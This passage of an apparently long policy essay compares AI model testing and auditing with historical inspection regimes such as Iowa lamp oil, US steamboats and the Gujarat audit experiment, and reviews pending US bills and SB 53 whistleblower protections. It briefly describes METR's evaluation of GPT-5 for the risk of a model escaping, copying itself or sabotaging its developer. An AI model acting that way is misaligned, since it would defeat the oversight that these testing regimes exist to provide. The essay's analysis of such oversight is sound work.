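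A practical compromise is to use a risk estimate to choose the capability threshold, and then apply that threshold from day to day. Testers would not have to estimate the number of terrorist groups each time a new model came out, but they would have a written reason for the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises legislators to state a policy's goal clearly, design the threshold to fit it, and be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. With the goal on record, a regulator who found that a hacking test had become too easy to distinguish between models could choose a harder one and work out a new passing score from the harm the old score was meant to prevent.

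## 2023 to 2026: who tests AI systems and who pays

AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own models and decide what to do about the results. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and a few outside organizations also test some models, but they usually need the developer's permission. In Iowa in the 1880s, by contrast, a dealer could not legally sell a barrel of lamp oil until a state inspector had tested it.

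### Developers as their own inspectors

A developer is in the best position to test its model thoroughly. Its staff can use a copy without refusal training, compare versions from different stages of training and study the model's internal workings. But the developer also pays the testers, writes the report and decides whether a bad result should delay the product. California and New York require large developers to publish some information about their testing but let them choose the tests.

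Companies sometimes report results that hurt them, as OpenAI did when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. If a company under more commercial pressure had judged the same evidence differently, outsiders might never have known there was any doubt.

Honest testers also miss things. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review note comparing early industrial safety laws with AI regulation, cites OpenAI's own testing of GPT-4, which failed to find many abilities that emerged after release. A small team cannot try everything that millions of users will, so these misses are a reason to add other testers but don't show that OpenAI's were biased.

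### Government testers

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), but it depends on developers for access to their models. Ansari notes that the institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, not under any statute, and that nobody has worked out how to check compliance if a developer stops co-operating.

AISI publishes results under its own name and has openly disagreed with Anthropic about why newer Claude models behaved better in its tests. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's fees might have found that harder. But AISI cannot stop a release, and if it antagonized a developer enough to lose early access, it would have to wait until the product was released to test it.

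The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no agreement for this because anyone can download the models' weights. The Omaha Daily Bee's staff did much the same in 1891 when they bought lamp oil from shops and tested it themselves.

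President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others that August. The White House had no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September, advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

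There may be good reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model on the questions. Those reasons do not justify hiding who does the testing, what standard the testers use or what happens to a model that fails.

The word "voluntary" may also understate the government's influence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) said that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. If this is right, officials can already delay a model's release under rules that the public cannot read.

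### METR's test of GPT-5

METR, a non-profit testing organization, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR wanted to know whether the model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, by escaping and copying itself, or by sabotaging its developer.

METR's main measure of GPT-5 was its time horizon, the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR defined a task's length as the time it took a skilled person. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which METR judged well short of what any of the three dangers would require.

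METR did not charge OpenAI for the work, although OpenAI gave it free access to the model. OpenAI also let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR could not check all of those answers, and its conclusion partly depended on them.

METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. The report was reassuring, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have approved an alarming one. The approval requirement therefore weakened the evidence, even if OpenAI changed nothing in the report.

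### The auditors due by New Year's Eve

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place for their technical safety controls, so an auditor who starts before then may have no agreed standard to audit against.

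| Tester | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides on publication | Who acts on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | Developer, within state law | Developer |
| AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | Developer, unless the weights are public | The institute, within any agreement | Developer, possibly under government pressure |
| METR, for GPT-5 | METR's donors | OpenAI | METR, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI |
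| Auditors under the December pledges | The company | The company | Not covered by the dated pledges | Not covered by the dated pledges |

ARI (2026) and other groups had already told Senate leaders in September that audits must be both mandatory and independent, because voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". These groups are campaigners, but the table supports their claim about access. Economists have tested the separate question of whether the source of an auditor's pay matters.

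### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In 2009 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan began a two-year experiment with the state regulator to test the effect of changing this. They published the results in 2013.

The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned each plant in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated the readings at some plants, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

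Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. This was not just because the researchers had found more honest auditors, since those who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant did not pay them.

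The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would make the median plant cleaner than about 58 per cent of the others. The effect is modest, and most of it came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

This is the best causal evidence available on how inspectors' pay affects their reports, but the researchers changed several things at once. A simple condition shows why that matters. An auditor gains from a false pass when

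q × V > p × L

Here q is the added chance of losing the client after an honest bad report, V is the value of that client's future fees, p is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L is what the auditor would lose if exposed.

Suppose an AI auditor has a contract worth $5 million over several years. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points (q), reporting honestly has an expected cost of $1.5 million. If a false report has a 5 per cent chance of exposure (p) and exposure would cost $10 million, lying has an expected cost of only $0.5 million. Random assignment removes the incentive to lie by bringing q close to zero. Back-checks that raise p to 20 per cent would also remove it, because the expected cost of lying would rise to $2 million. Gujarat's auditors got both, plus the bonus for accuracy, so nobody can say how much central payment would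 have achieved alone.

There are other reasons for caution about AI. AI evaluators have no agreed test, so a lenient auditor can call a doubtful result a difference in method, whereas Gujarat's engineers could repeat a reading with a standard instrument. Only six companies are in the accord, so losing one client could ruin a specialist firm. The companies' pledges also set no penalty for a bad audit, while a regulator could punish a Gujarat plant for a bad reading.

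Back-checks should be easier for AI than for factories, because a second team can run the same test on the same model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

Iowa's oil inspection had half of Gujarat's reform, since owners paid a set fee and could not choose their deputy. It lacked a routine check on the deputies, who were lending out their stencils within about a year. A Minnesota Senate committee found that the oil companies were paying the inspector, so even the first half of the reform had failed there.

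### Steamboats, 1838 to 1871

American steamboat inspection offers a longer history, in which Congress changed the law three times. The account here mostly follows *Boiler Wrecks*.

In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 of the 260 to 280 people aboard died or went missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. Owners now needed a certificate from an inspector. The local federal judge appointed the inspector, and the owner paid him for each inspection. The inspector had to understand steamboats but could have no financial interest in building them. He had to judge whether the hull was sound, the boilers safe and the lifeboats "suitable", but the Act didn't define any of these words.

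Judges often appointed inspectors with doubtful qualifications, because people who understood steamboats usually had money in them, and every inspector applied his own standard. On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire while racing another boat down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. At least 70 people died. Courts acquitted the surviving officers. According to the note, the acquittals imply that the boat had its certificate and that some inspector had thought two lifeboats enough.

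Congress passed a second Act 33 days later. It listed the materials allowed for boilers and required a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector pumps a boiler full of water under pressure to see whether it holds. It also specified the safety equipment each boat must carry and required pilots and engineers to prove their competence. Inspectors began to receive salaries instead of fees.

Steamboats became safer, but the new rules did not prevent the *Sultana* disaster. In April 1865 a boiler exploded near Memphis as the boat carried more than 2,400 people up the Mississippi, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. More than 1,700 people probably died. A boilermaker had at first refused to patch the damaged boiler without a larger repair, but he gave in when the crew pressured him. Corrupt contracting had encouraged the overloading.

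The third Act, in 1871, dealt with enforcement. It created a national Steamboat Inspection Service with common qualifications for inspectors and power to write detailed rules, investigate accidents and limit passenger numbers. In June 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York and more than a thousand people died, only weeks after the service's inspectors had passed it with rotten life preservers on board. The note is therefore too generous in concluding that steamboat safety never needed such a large reform again.

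The note also compares the vague Act of 1838 with California's vetoed AI bill, SB 1047, which left many technical details to a state agency. But the Act of 1871 also left details to an agency, and the note treats it as the successful one of the three. The problem in 1838 was that Congress left the details to scattered individuals with no common standard or supervisor.

| | Iowa oil inspectors, 1884 | Steamboat inspectors after 1871 | Auditors under the AI companies' pledges |
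|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Governor; he picks the State Inspector, who picks deputies | Federal government | The company |
| Who pays them | Owner of the oil, by set fee | Federal government, by salary | The company |
| Standard | Flash point of 100°F in a closed cup | National rules on hulls, boilers and equipment | The company's own, due by the end of January 2027 |
| If the product fails | No sale as lamp oil | No certificate to carry passengers | Not covered by the dated pledges |

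By this comparison, the AI auditors are weaker than Iowa's deputies in every row, and the deputies were not especially strong. In all three columns, changes made after an inspection can invalidate its result. Repairs between inspections determined whether the *Sultana*'s boiler was legal, and a dealer could add naphtha to an approved barrel. A developer can likewise retrain a model or give it new tools after an audit, so the audit needs to specify which changes require another one.

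### Do outsiders know enough?

The strongest objection to independent evaluators is that they may be worse at the job. The best researchers mostly work for the developers, which can pay them more and give them far more computing power. An outsider who can only send the model questions may measure how often it refuses, rather than what it could do for an attacker who got around the refusals.

A weak test can do harm if people take it to mean the model is safe. Suppose a developer's own team gets a model to complete a dangerous task in 60 per cent of attempts, while an outside team with one week and only chat access succeeds in 10 per cent. A minister would be wrong to trust the outside result just because it is more independent, since it is also less accurate.

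A regulator that excludes experts with a stake in the outcome can be left with amateurs. Judges faced this problem with steamboats in 1838, and so did the Home Office when it relied on Boverton Redwood, the importers' former chemist.

Much of the gap, though, comes from limited access, which a law could fix. It could entitle evaluators to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, a view of its reasoning, enough computing time, and truthful answers about how it was trained. The developer's engineers could also run the tests while an outsider chose the tasks and read the full logs. This would use the company's skill without letting the company decide what counts as a pass. Outside evaluators' own skill would take longer to build, and a government would have to pay for it.

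Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators, meaning legal protection for people who test a model in good faith. This protection would help researchers whom no developer has invited, but those researchers could still test only the public version.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues write that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

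| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government-set safety standards |
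| Power to block | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block release; emergency halts almost at once |
| Status | Revised bill, not law | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the first version on 23 July with two more members from each party, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). That version used California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

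In that version, larger companies would have had more duties. Any developer above the threshold would have had to report on its models and on incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have needed an annual independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, adds that licensed verification organizations would have continually assessed "very large" developers. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce Secretary would have been able to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one used only inside the company.

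The July version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on AI transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the July bill as the start of a competitive market in verifiers. Competition could attract skilled people and produce better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient verifiers, as it did in Gujarat before the experiment. Licensing helps only if the regulator checks verifiers' work and revokes licences when that work is poor. The scheme would be stronger if the regulator assigned verifiers at random within each specialty and paid them from a levy on developers.

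The SAFE AI Act would avoid that market by having the government test models before companies use them internally and before they sell them. In September, Schiff also called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

Evaluators who spend every day in a company's offices will see much more than visitors do. They may also come to share its outlook, or hope for a job there. Moving them between companies every year or so would reduce that risk, but they would know each company's systems less well.

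Hashim and colleagues consider delay the draft's biggest weakness, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the compute used for leading models keeps doubling every six months, it will have grown eightfold by then.

Developers are also trying to shape the law. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a leaked draft that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. That is one critic's reading of a draft, but Nebraska's newspapers made a similar charge about Standard Oil and the state's oil law. In both cases, the company had much the same interest in the wording of its own inspection law.

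### Whistleblowers under SB 53

An evaluator can report only what the company lets it see. Employees see more, and California's SB 53 protects some of them if they speak up. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe this. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

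Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must give whoever made the report monthly updates on what the company has done about it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

By Lloyd's account, an Iowa deputy lost his post after complaining about stencils being lent out. A rule like California's is meant for such cases, since it would have required the state to justify removing him.

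But the special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered the same danger by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts, and a dangerous model may not be illegal. Outside evaluators are not employees, so the special protection does not cover them either. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used such evaluators, but an evaluator who reported an alarming finding to the attorney general could still lose the contract.
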